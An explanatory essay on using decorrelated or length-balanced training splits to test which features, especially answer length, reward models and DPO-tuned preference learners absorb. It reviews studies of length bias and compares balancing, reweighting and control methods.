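# Decorrelated training splits as a test of what preference learners absorb

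## What a decorrelated training split tests

Companies that build chat assistants usually finish training a language model on judgements about its answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the verdict form a preference pair, and a model that learns from such pairs is a preference learner. Its developers want it to learn what makes an answer good, but it often also learns properties that merely correlate with the verdicts. Length is the standard example. If judges chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, a learner can reduce its training error by favouring length, even where the extra words didn't make the answer more helpful.

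Training on a decorrelated split is one way to test how much a preference learner has absorbed a suspected property of the answers. The experimenter selects or reweights the preference pairs until the property no longer predicts which answer won, trains a new learner on them, and compares it with a learner from ordinary training. This procedure can produce quite different training sets, which support different conclusions.

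### From preference pairs to scores

Most preference learning rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

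With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so judges should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the difference matters. Anything the two answers share, such as the difficulty of the prompt, cancels out.

A reward model is a network that produces these scores. Training adjusts it to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the answer with score 2 won and 1.31 if it lost. Developers then use reinforcement learning to tune a language model towards answers that score well, with a separate penalty for moving far from its starting point.

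Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked the reinforcement-learning problem backwards and derived the reward for which a given tuned model would be the best solution. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, and so cancels within a pair, that reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

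Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model being trained gives the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, normally the one training started from, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. DPO puts this implicit score into the same loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that has raised the winner's log-probability by 4 and lowered the loser's by 6, relative to the reference, has a score gap of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which again gives a predicted preference of 73%. An experimenter can treat reward models and DPO-tuned language models alike, because both assign scores and both can reduce the loss by scoring answers on any property that separates winners from losers.

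### Shortcut features, core features and reliance

A core feature is a property that makes an answer better by the intended standard. Factual correctness is a likely example. A shortcut feature predicts the verdict in the training data but is not what the verdict should measure. Reliance is how much the learner's score changes when the shortcut feature changes and the core features stay the same.

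Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 to the score for every token (a word or piece of a word). If two answers are equally good but one is 100 tokens longer, the longer one scores half a point higher, which raises its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 62%. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) write the score gap in DPO as the sum of a core part and a shortcut part, assuming for simplicity that scores are linear in the features. They measure reliance on the shortcut by the average square of the shortcut part, so a preference for shorter answers counts as much as an equally strong preference for longer ones.

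A reward model can come to rely on a shortcut such as length in two ways. Length differences may predict the winner directly, or they may accompany differences in a core feature, because thorough answers run longer, and inherit some of its predictive value. Both correlations are properties of the population the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from that population does not change the model's reliance on length. For this reason, researchers are interested in changing the composition of a training set instead of its size. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the practical symptom as a steep drop in the reward model's accuracy on pairs where the shortcut no longer predicts the verdict.

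Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on a standard that somebody has to supply. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify them by at least three rules, using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures made the same way. The network learned position, which most people would call a failure, but the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Length is less clear-cut than position. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in reinforcement learning from human feedback, grants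 that length may be legitimate to optimise, since a longer answer may also be more informative. To someone who asked for one line, the extra length is a defect. A split experiment can measure how much a learner uses length, but deciding whether it should use length requires a standard.

### Several training sets from the same thousand pairs

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 preference pairs, the longer answer won 650 and the shorter answer 350, so a rule that always picks the longer answer is right 65% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found somewhat lower rates in three real datasets: 55.7% for human verdicts on long answers to questions, 59.6% for answers ranked by upvotes on Stack Exchange, and 63.1% for machine-made dialogue pairs. A reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would learn from the hypothetical set a score gap of ln(650/350) ≈ 0.62 in favour of the longer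 answer, because σ(0.62) = 0.65 reproduces the observed share.

| Training set | Pairs | Longer answer won | What training on it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced split | 700 | 350 | What the learner takes up when length varies but predicts nothing |
| Matched split | 200 | (lengths nearly equal) | What it takes up when length hardly varies |
| Conflict pairs | 350 | 0 | How readily it learns the opposite rule |
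| Shortcut-heavy set | 650 | 650 | How far reliance goes when no pair contradicts the shortcut |
| Random subset | 700 | about 455 | What the loss of 300 pairs does by itself |

For the balanced split, the experimenter keeps the 350 pairs that the shorter answer won and draws 350 at random from the rest. The limited reward model now converges to ln(350/350) = 0. A full-sized learner is still trained on answers of very different lengths, but in theory nothing in the loss sustains a preference for length.

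Having equal numbers of longer and shorter winners doesn't fully balance a split for length. If the winner is 80 tokens longer on average in one half of the split and 20 tokens shorter on average in the other, winners are still 30 tokens longer overall, and a preference learner can gain by scoring longer responses higher. Singhal and colleagues therefore also balanced the size of the difference by sorting pairs by length difference into bins of ten. If more pairs had a winner 20 tokens longer than had a winner 20 tokens shorter, for example, they discarded the surplus.

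The experimenter can also keep all 1,000 pairs and multiply the loss on each of the 350 by 650/350, or about 1.86. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes the options for classification problems with classes of unequal size: subsetting discards examples from the larger class, upsampling draws the smaller class more often, and upweighting raises the smaller class's share of the loss. Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent in expectation. All three methods also apply to preference pairs, with "the longer answer won" and "the shorter answer won" as the classes.

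A matched split keeps only pairs whose answers are nearly equal in length, say within ten tokens, which might leave 200 of the 1,000. Length cannot help the learner on these pairs, but training doesn't discourage its use either. In a linear score, the loss changes a feature's weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ in that feature, so the weight stays the same when they don't differ. A learner that favoured length after earlier training can therefore continue to favour it. The balanced split, in which lengths differ but don't predict which answer is preferred, pushes that bias back towards zero. A matched split is better for testing what can be learned about quality without help from length, but poor for correcting a learner that already favours length.

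The 350 conflict pairs, in which the shortcut would reject the preferred answer, serve mostly as a test set, since a pure length rule gets every one of them wrong. Training on them would be no more neutral than training on the original data, because "always pick the shorter answer" is right for every pair and the limited reward model would learn that rule.

The experimenter can also build a set that deliberately favors the shortcut, either by using only the 650 pairs that the longer answer won or by adding 34 conflict pairs so that the longer answer wins 95% of the time. This shows how much the learner relies on a shortcut that almost never fails. It also tests the measurements, because if a readout detects no reliance on the shortcut after this training, a similar result after balanced training means little.

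Counting the correlations in a training set does not show how much a network will rely on each one. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) built training sets with deliberate shortcuts from breast MRI scans. The task was to tell image slices with a tumour from slices without one. In one set, all tumour slices came from scanners of one magnetic field strength and all tumour-free slices from scanners of another. A standard image network reached 99% accuracy on validation data with the same bias but 52% on unbiased test patients. When the label was tied to the patients' ethnicity instead, the same network's accuracy fell only from 85% to 72%, and when it was tied to the type of surgery, accuracy did not fall (70% and 74%). Each feature was correlated with the label in its own training set by construction, but the network relied on them to different degrees.

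### Three readouts

The most common measure is the change in accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the learner gives the winner the higher score. It is easy to misread because held-out pairs from the original data have the same 65% tilt toward longer answers. Suppose a learner from ordinary training gets 85% right on held-out pairs that the longer answer won and 45% on conflict pairs, while a learner from the balanced split gets 74% and 66%. Both score about 71% overall on the original held-out data. On a balanced test set, the first scores 65% and the second 70%.

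A second measure is accuracy on pairs that agree with the shortcut minus accuracy on conflict pairs. In the example, this gap falls from 40 points to 8, whereas a pure length rule would have a gap of 100. A learner that doesn't rely on the shortcut could still have a gap above zero, because conflict pairs may be harder or their verdicts less reliable. Comparing two learners on the same test pairs is therefore safer than interpreting the size of either gap on its own.

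The remaining readout is the correlation between feature and score. Singhal and colleagues computed the correlation between length and reward across eight generated answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. They compared answers within a prompt because some prompts call for longer answers, and those differences between prompts would produce a correlation by themselves. This readout is easy to compute because it needs no preference labels. But it measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how steeply. A reward model that adds a thousandth of a point per token to otherwise identical scores has a perfect correlation, even though it barely relies on length. The correlation will also be positive for a perfectly accurate reward model if longer answers to a prompt really are better.

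All three are stand-ins for reliance, which is defined with the core features held fixed. A counterfactual pair, an answer and a rewrite meant to differ only in length, comes closer to that definition. A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from the model's internal activations. It shows whether the information is present, but not whether the score depends on it.

### The size-matched control

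The balanced split has 300 fewer pairs than the original data. A learner trained on less data is usually less accurate, and its scores may also track every feature, including length, more weakly. Comparing it with a learner trained on all 1,000 pairs therefore mixes the effect of decorrelation with the effect of having less data. A third learner can separate the two if it is trained on 700 pairs drawn at random, with the longer answer winning in about 455 of them. If this learner gets 83% on agreeing pairs and 44% on conflict pairs, its gap is 39 points. Losing 300 pairs then explains one point of the gap's fall from 40 to 8, and decorrelation explains the other 31. The control for the conflict pairs needs 350 random pairs, and the control for the matched split needs 200. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size less than subsetting does. For the upweighted set it is about 910, using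 the usual formula of the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

The MRI experiments show how much the size of the comparison set matters. Won and colleagues trained the same network on three randomly sampled sets of 150, 400 and 600 patients, and it reached 77%, 77% and 82% on the test patients. When trained on the ethnicity set of 200 patients, it reached 72%. The shortcut therefore seems to lower the score by ten points compared with the largest random set, but by only five compared with the one closest in size. For the two strong shortcuts, they also repeated the experiment ten times with different patients, which is worth imitating because a single random subset can give a good result by chance.

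Selection changes more than the size of the training set. Discarding pairs by length may also change the mix of topics or remove the pairs with the widest gap in quality. Ideally, the training sets being compared would differ only in the suspected signal. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) comes close to this for DPO by comparing two training sets with the same prompts and the same underlying difference in quality. The answers in one set come from a single pair of models, and those in the other come from a large pool. If the learner picked up only quality, training should go much the same on both sets. It did not, which suggests that the learner also picked up some other regularity in the single pair's answers.

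### Testing on a slice and retraining on a split

Many studies only run a finished reward model on conflict pairs, which takes just an afternoon. This test shows how that model behaves on a slice of the data, but not why. Poor accuracy on conflict pairs may come from the composition of the training set, a bias the model had before it saw any preference pair, an inability to detect the core feature, or bad labels in the slice. Retraining on a different split changes only the composition of the training set, so a change in behaviour can be attributed to it. Retraining takes more computing time, and the result concerns a new model. It is evidence about what a given kind of learner absorbs from given data, and it does not change the reward model already in use.

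Researchers worked out this distinction on other tasks well before they applied it to preference pairs. Much of the work was in natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on SNLI, a large dataset for this task, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, and they tended to use words such as "nobody" or "never" for contradictions. Full models scored about 93% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and about 71% on those it got wrong. This comparison was an early use of the agreement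 gap.

Such a classifier is called a partial-input baseline, and "always pick the longer answer" is its counterpart for preference pairs. Its success proves that a cue exists, but not that models use it, a distinction that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) still has to draw for current model judges. Its failure proves less than people assumed, because the dataset may still contain cues that are visible only with the full input. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, while a model with the full input can read the label off the premise. Milder cases occur in the real data, where adding a single noun from the premise let a hypothesis-only model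 solve 15% of the examples it had previously missed. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers without access to the premise also reached high accuracy on machine-written data.

Challenge sets look for shortcuts by testing the model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same for "The actor was paid by the judge". In the training data, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. On sentences built for the test, four models were almost always correct when the rule gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it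 gave the wrong one, where chance was 50%.

That was a slice test, so it could not show whether the models were capable of doing better. McCoy and colleagues therefore retrained them with 30,000 added examples in the style of the challenge set, equal to about 8% of the original training data. Most of the models then did very well, so capacity had not been the main obstacle. The exception was a model that ignores word order, which could not have solved some of the cases. But the improvement was uneven. When the researchers withheld passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow, but left in passives whose hypothesis does not, the language model BERT scored 0% on the withheld kind, probably because it had learned to answer no whenever it saw a passive.

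Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this into a general procedure in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. A trained model is trained further on a few challenge examples, then retested on both the challenge set and the original test. If it recovers on the challenge set without getting worse on the original test, the data was at fault. If neither score moves, the model itself is probably at fault. For two challenge sets that added distracting phrases, 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap between one model's original and challenge scores. For misspelled words, the gap barely narrowed. For numerical reasoning, the gap closed completely but accuracy on the original test fell. Three crude rules could solve over 80% of that challenge set, so the corrective data had introduced a shortcut of its own.

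Gururangan and colleagues had seen a related danger in training only on hard examples. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a predictor of the other two labels. They suggested balancing artifacts across labels instead. *HypoNLI* (2020) tried to do this by down-sampling the training data, which makes the resulting training set an early decorrelated split.

The clearest evidence of what such a split changes comes from image classification. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same network on photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, depending on the training set. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively,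 but accuracy on a plain grey background was about 94% in all three cases. All three networks had learned to recognise the birds, and the correlation changed how much weight the background had in the final decision. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set therefore recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Researchers still dispute how generally retraining the last layer works. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical images and found that it could improve performance on the worst groups, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Why it works is clearer. Hill and colleagues controlled for the quantity of data and found that retraining on a held-out set helped when the set was better balanced than the original, but not when it had the same imbalance. These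 results did not support their initial suspicion that the benefit came from a subtle effect of fitting the last layer on fresh data.

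## Reward models trained on length-balanced pairs

Answers tend to get longer when developers tune a language model against a reward model. Papers from 2020 onwards reported this, and most treated it as a side effect of the tuning algorithm. In October 2023, Singhal and colleagues traced it to the reward models instead. They also trained reward models on pairs balanced for length, and later studies use their method as a baseline.

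*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reported the same length bias. When they scored 4,000 generated answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the scores rose strongly with length. To correct this, they left the training pairs unchanged and trained a second, much smaller reward model alongside the main one. They added noise to the smaller model's input to obscure the meaning, so that it would learn the length signal, and then discarded it. This may produce a better reward model, but it doesn't show what a model learns from data in which length doesn't predict which answer is preferred.

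### Three datasets and one base model

Singhal and colleagues chose datasets whose labels come from different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, averaging 169 tokens per answer and labeled by people. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, averaging 236 tokens and labeled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of short dialogue replies, averaging 45 tokens. A language model wrote both replies in each pair under different instructions, such as an added request for unhelpful output, and the label was set by the instruction, not by anyone's judgment of the replies.

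All the main experiments used LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023. Reinforcement learning against the ordinary reward models lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see where the extra reward came from, the researchers sorted answers from before and after tuning into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bucket. Only 2% of the gain on WebGPT remained at equal length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before tuning, which probably explains part of Stack's higher percentage.

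Several changes to the tuning stage reduced the growth in length, but length always ended above its starting point. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the reward from improving on two of the datasets. These results suggested that the growth came from the reward model and its training pairs.

### Accuracy and length correlation after balancing

The researchers balanced the length differences in each dataset using ten-token bins. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the average within-prompt correlation between length and score.

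| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always pick the longer answer) | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced pairs | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Original pairs plus random pairings | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Half the pairs, selected by confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

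On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's correlation with length, but also nearly all of its accuracy above chance. Its accuracy was 52.6%, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing, since the standard error is around 1.25 points with about 1,600 test pairs. A reward model that scores answers at random also has a correlation near zero, so the −0.13 isn't evidence that the model works well. Even the ordinary model had beaten the rule of picking the longer answer by less than six points.

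The Stack result is encouraging because the correlation with length disappeared while accuracy stayed 12 points above chance, so this model had learned something other than length. Singhal and colleagues single out Stack as the only one of the three where both happened after balancing.

The RLCD results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by seven points, but the correlation between score and length barely changed. The reward model may still rely on length, since even a linear model can keep weight on a balanced feature when that feature offsets the influence of another. But one reply in each pair was generated with an instruction to be unhelpful, and helpful replies probably contain more content. If the reward model learned to score content, and longer generated replies have more of it, score will rise with length even if the model doesn't rely on length. The correlation can't distinguish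 between these explanations, but testing the model on replies rewritten to add words without adding content could.

### How much of the lost accuracy is lost data

The study's appendix lists the original training sizes (18,000 pairs for WebGPT, 100,000 for Stack and 40,000 for RLCD) but not the sizes after balancing. The study also has no control trained on a random subset of the same size as the balanced set.

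The published shares limit how much data balancing could keep. Each pair won by the shorter answer needs a partner won by the longer one, so the WebGPT split can hold at most 2 × 44.3% = 88.6% of the original pairs. The limits for Stack and RLCD are 81% and 74%. The actual splits are smaller if longer answers win more often in some bins and shorter answers win more often in others. If longer answers win more often in most bins, balancing removed between about a tenth and a quarter of the data.

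The reward model in the last row of the table trained on only half of the pairs, which allows a rough comparison. It lost 2.7 points on WebGPT and 2.8 on RLCD, while the model trained on balanced pairs lost 8.9 and 6.9. Data loss alone therefore seems a poor explanation for the effect of balancing on those two datasets. On Stack, the half-sized set did worse than the balanced one, so data loss remains a possible explanation there. The comparison is a weak control because the researchers selected the half by an earlier reward model's confidence rather than at random.

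The test sets matter more, because they share the original data's tilt towards longer answers, so a reward model that stops using length loses accuracy on them. Singhal and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for pairs that agree with the length rule and pairs that conflict with it, but Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They repeated the balancing on WebGPT with the same ten-token bins and a different base model, Vicuna-7B. Overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%, and the correlation between length and score went from 0.51 to −0.11. The table below converts their failure rates into accuracies. The last column weights the two kinds of pair equally, as a balanced test set would.

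| Reward model on WebGPT | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
| Length-balanced pairs | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The ordinary reward model scored below chance on conflict pairs. Training on length-balanced pairs raised accuracy there by 27 points and lowered it by 25 points on the other pairs. With the two groups weighted equally, the balanced reward model is one point more accurate, despite training on fewer pairs. Its lower overall accuracy therefore reflects the composition of the test set, and these figures show no sign that it became worse at recognising good answers.

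This doesn't change the 2023 WebGPT result, where the balanced reward model had almost no accuracy left to redistribute, but it shows that the collapse was not inevitable on that dataset. Bu and colleagues also balanced the data for two other base models, and accuracy fell from 64.5% to 61.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 63.3% to 57.6% for Vicuna-13B. The ordinary reward models were trained on the same pairs, yet their scores already correlated with length to different degrees (0.44 and 0.27), so what a model learns from a biased dataset also depends on the model.

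Making length uninformative in one collection of questions and answers didn't make the reward model's scores independent of length on other data. On a set of dialogues from outside the training domain, the scores' correlation with length fell from 0.66 to 0.32.

### Random pairings and easy examples

The fourth row of the first table comes from adding 25% more data instead of removing any. For each added pair, Singhal and colleagues took a prompt's losing answer and marked it as preferred over a winning answer to an unrelated prompt. An answer that addresses the prompt should beat a good answer that doesn't, so these pairs reward relevance and encourage the model to rely less on style.

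Accuracy held steady or rose slightly on all three datasets, and the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. Part of that fall may come from length rather than relevance. Former losers are shorter on average and former winners longer, so swapping their roles should add pairs in which the shorter answer tends to win, and these would act as a weak set of conflict pairs. An experiment that matched the random pairings for length would show how much of the benefit depends on length. The distinction matters for explaining why the method works, though apparently not for using it.

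The truncated sets test a different idea, that a particular group of examples teaches the model to rely on length. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model, recorded its average confidence in each verdict during training, and retrained on a middle band of confidence containing half of the pairs. The correlation with length fell substantially only on Stack, where accuracy also fell by more than ten points.

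The confidence records were more informative than the retraining. The researchers trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and plotted the model's average confidence on each pair against how much that confidence varied. Most WebGPT pairs sat in a tight cluster, with little variation and no lean towards the correct verdict. The plots for Stack and RLCD tilted upwards because the model learned to get a group of pairs right with growing confidence. When the researchers removed the easy pairs from RLCD, its plot came to resemble the one for WebGPT. They took this as support for the view that a strong length bias results when the model cannot find clear features in most of its training data and falls back on length.

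That would explain why balancing worked better on Stack than on WebGPT. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from three datasets that differ in size, subject, answer length and source of labels. Using a larger base model, LLaMA-2 13B, made the reward models only marginally more accurate.

### What happened to the generated answers

Singhal and colleagues next tuned language models against the balanced reward models, skipping WebGPT, where the balanced reward model was near chance. On Stack, the tuned model wrote shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning. OpenAI language models, standing in for human annotators, preferred these answers to those from ordinary tuning 57% of the time. Such judges may favour length themselves, which makes their preference for the shorter answers more convincing.

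Ordinary tuning had lengthened the Stack answers to an average of 257 tokens, the experiment's length limit, so many of them were probably cut off. A shorter answer could have won because it was complete. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because random pairing produced answers of 256 tokens, about as long as the ordinary ones, and the judges still preferred them 58% of the time. So on this dataset a reward model could improve the answers without shortening them.

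The RLCD results were the opposite. Balancing cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 82, and the judges preferred the new answers only 44% of the time. With random pairing, answers grew to 112 tokens, even though that reward model's scores correlated more weakly with length than the ordinary model's. A correlation measured on the starting model's answers does not reliably predict the effect of optimisation, because tuning moves the answers outside the measured range.

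Bu and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage on WebGPT. Tuning against the balanced reward model shortened the average answer from 198 tokens to 125, while tuning against the ordinary one lengthened it to 261. GPT-4o preferred the balanced model's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 45%, with ties in the rest. The drop below the starting length fits the balanced model's slightly negative correlation with length, since it had learned nothing in favour of longer answers.

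### Whether length is a shortcut at all

Length balancing is based on the assumption that a reward model should ignore length. If people prefer longer answers because those answers contain more, a balanced split removes pairs that carry information about quality.

Singhal and colleagues, who grant the point, have a narrower complaint. Reward models are supposed to capture many aspects of a good answer, and on WebGPT almost none of the reward gain survived a comparison at equal length. To press the point, they threw out the learned reward and replaced it with a formula,

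$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which peaks when an answer reaches a target length $L$ (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD). Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for a learned reward model. The figures were 59% against 58% on Stack and 64% against 63% on RLCD. A formula that cannot read did as well as a model trained on tens of thousands of verdicts.

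The experiment shows that the learned reward models added little, but also that rewarding length produced answers the judges liked. The judges' own preference for length does not seem to explain this, because sampling eight answers and keeping the longest did worse. On WebGPT, that method produced 141-token answers and won 48% of comparisons, while training on the length formula produced 118-token answers and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged padding and repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Rewarding length under the right constraint can apparently improve content, so a correlation with length is not necessarily a defect.

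Bu and colleagues take the objection further and argue that how much length should count depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" may want detail, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct answer. Their reward model has one output for quality, another for length, and a third that sets the weight of the length score from the prompt alone. It reached 63.2% accuracy on WebGPT, slightly above ordinary training, with a correlation of −0.02, and had the best equal-weight average in the table above. Tuning against it gave answers of 228 tokens, which GPT-4o preferred to the ordinary model's answers by 37% to 28%.

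That is good evidence that a uniform correction wastes information. Bu and colleagues also report that balancing raised the failure rate on "length-sensitive" data from 19% to 44%, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on the side effects of correcting single biases, repeats the increase as a drawback of balancing. But the increase doesn't show that balancing harms prompts that call for detail, because Bu and colleagues classed a pair as length-sensitive whenever the longer answer had won, whatever the prompt asked for. A reward model that favours length gets many of those pairs right just by preferring the longer answer, so its failure rate on them must rise when it stops doing so. A test of whether balancing harms prompts that call for detail would have to identify those prompts without looking at which answer won.

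Whether a reward model favours longer or shorter responses depends on what the judgements it is trained on measure. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgements of harmlessness, the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3, presumably because a brief refusal is often the safest reply.

### Length bias that follows a curve

Balancing by length difference has a further weakness when the effect of length is nonlinear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained an ordinary reward model on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained a network of about 6,400 parameters to predict the scores from length alone. Scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. They did not hold quality fixed, so some of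 the initial rise may reflect better answers, since a ten-token answer often leaves something out.

A curve like this can still predict the winner when length differences are symmetric. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs with answers of 30 and 50 tokens, where the longer answer won 70, and another 100 pairs with answers of 400 and 420 tokens, where the shorter answer won 70. Across all 200 pairs, the winner is 20 tokens longer in half and 20 tokens shorter in the other half, so the procedure discards nothing. Yet a score that rises with length among short answers and falls among long ones gets 140 of the 200 pairs right from length alone. To remove this signal, the experimenter would have to balance the short pairs and the long pairs separately, which leaves 120 pairs. Balancing on both answers' lengths is a stricter test than balancing on the difference, but it discards more data.

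Zhao and colleagues did not train on balanced splits, so it is unknown whether real datasets contain much of this leftover signal. They instead corrected the reward model during training by adding a term that penalizes correlation between its scores and the fitted curve, and updating the curve as the model changed. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on conflict pairs. Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% and 69.8%). With Gemma2-9B, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 33 percentage points to 3, and overall accuracy rose by one point. A reward model can therefore lose most of its length advantage with little loss of overall accuracy, even on a test set where the preferred answer is longer in 58% of pairs.

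The curvature contributed less than the paper's framing implies. When the researchers replaced their network with a straight line, the reward model's picks for the best of eight answers won 71.7% of comparisons after adjustment for length, compared with 72.6% for the full method and 69.3% for the uncorrected reward model. A linear correction therefore gets most of the benefit, though a polynomial fit did worse than no correction. The curve is still a reason to check more than the average difference in an experiment meant to establish that length predicts nothing.

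Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the right correlation with length is zero, since users sometimes ask for detail.

### Length bias in recent reward models

Leading reward models have changed a lot since 2023. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, where correctness is easy to hold fixed. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model unaffected by padding should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

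An older reward model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was padded. It had learned to prefer longer answers and had learned little about mathematics. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% for the reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 84.9% to 71.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, and by about 8 and 12 points for the other two. People might well mark down a padded solution to a simple problem, but these models ranked wrong answers above correct ones because the correct ones were wordy.

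Fein and colleagues connect this to the training data, which the developers of the newer models had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. This reading is reasonable, and the small negative correlations after balancing on WebGPT are consistent with it. But the researchers did not retrain any of the models on uncurated pairs, so other differences between the old and new models could be responsible.

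Broader measures still show a mild preference for length. On RewardBench 2, a general test set for reward models, the correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork's Llama-based model, which had penalised padding in the maths test. This is compatible with the maths result, because good answers to varied prompts can be longer on average even though padding a correct solution makes it worse. Among 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in magnitude across the five models. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports similar figures for a reward model choosing among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The winners were 7.5% longer than the rejected answers, and the longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice.

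Answers can also grow longer in training that doesn't use preference pairs. Some developers now score answers against a written list of criteria, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which answers grew longer under this kind of training. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight in those lists, and longer answers to the same prompt satisfied more of them. Length was not linked to satisfying criteria that require something to be absent. Rebalancing pairs cannot help with this kind of training, but changing the mix of criteria might.

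## Why a model can still learn a feature that has been balanced

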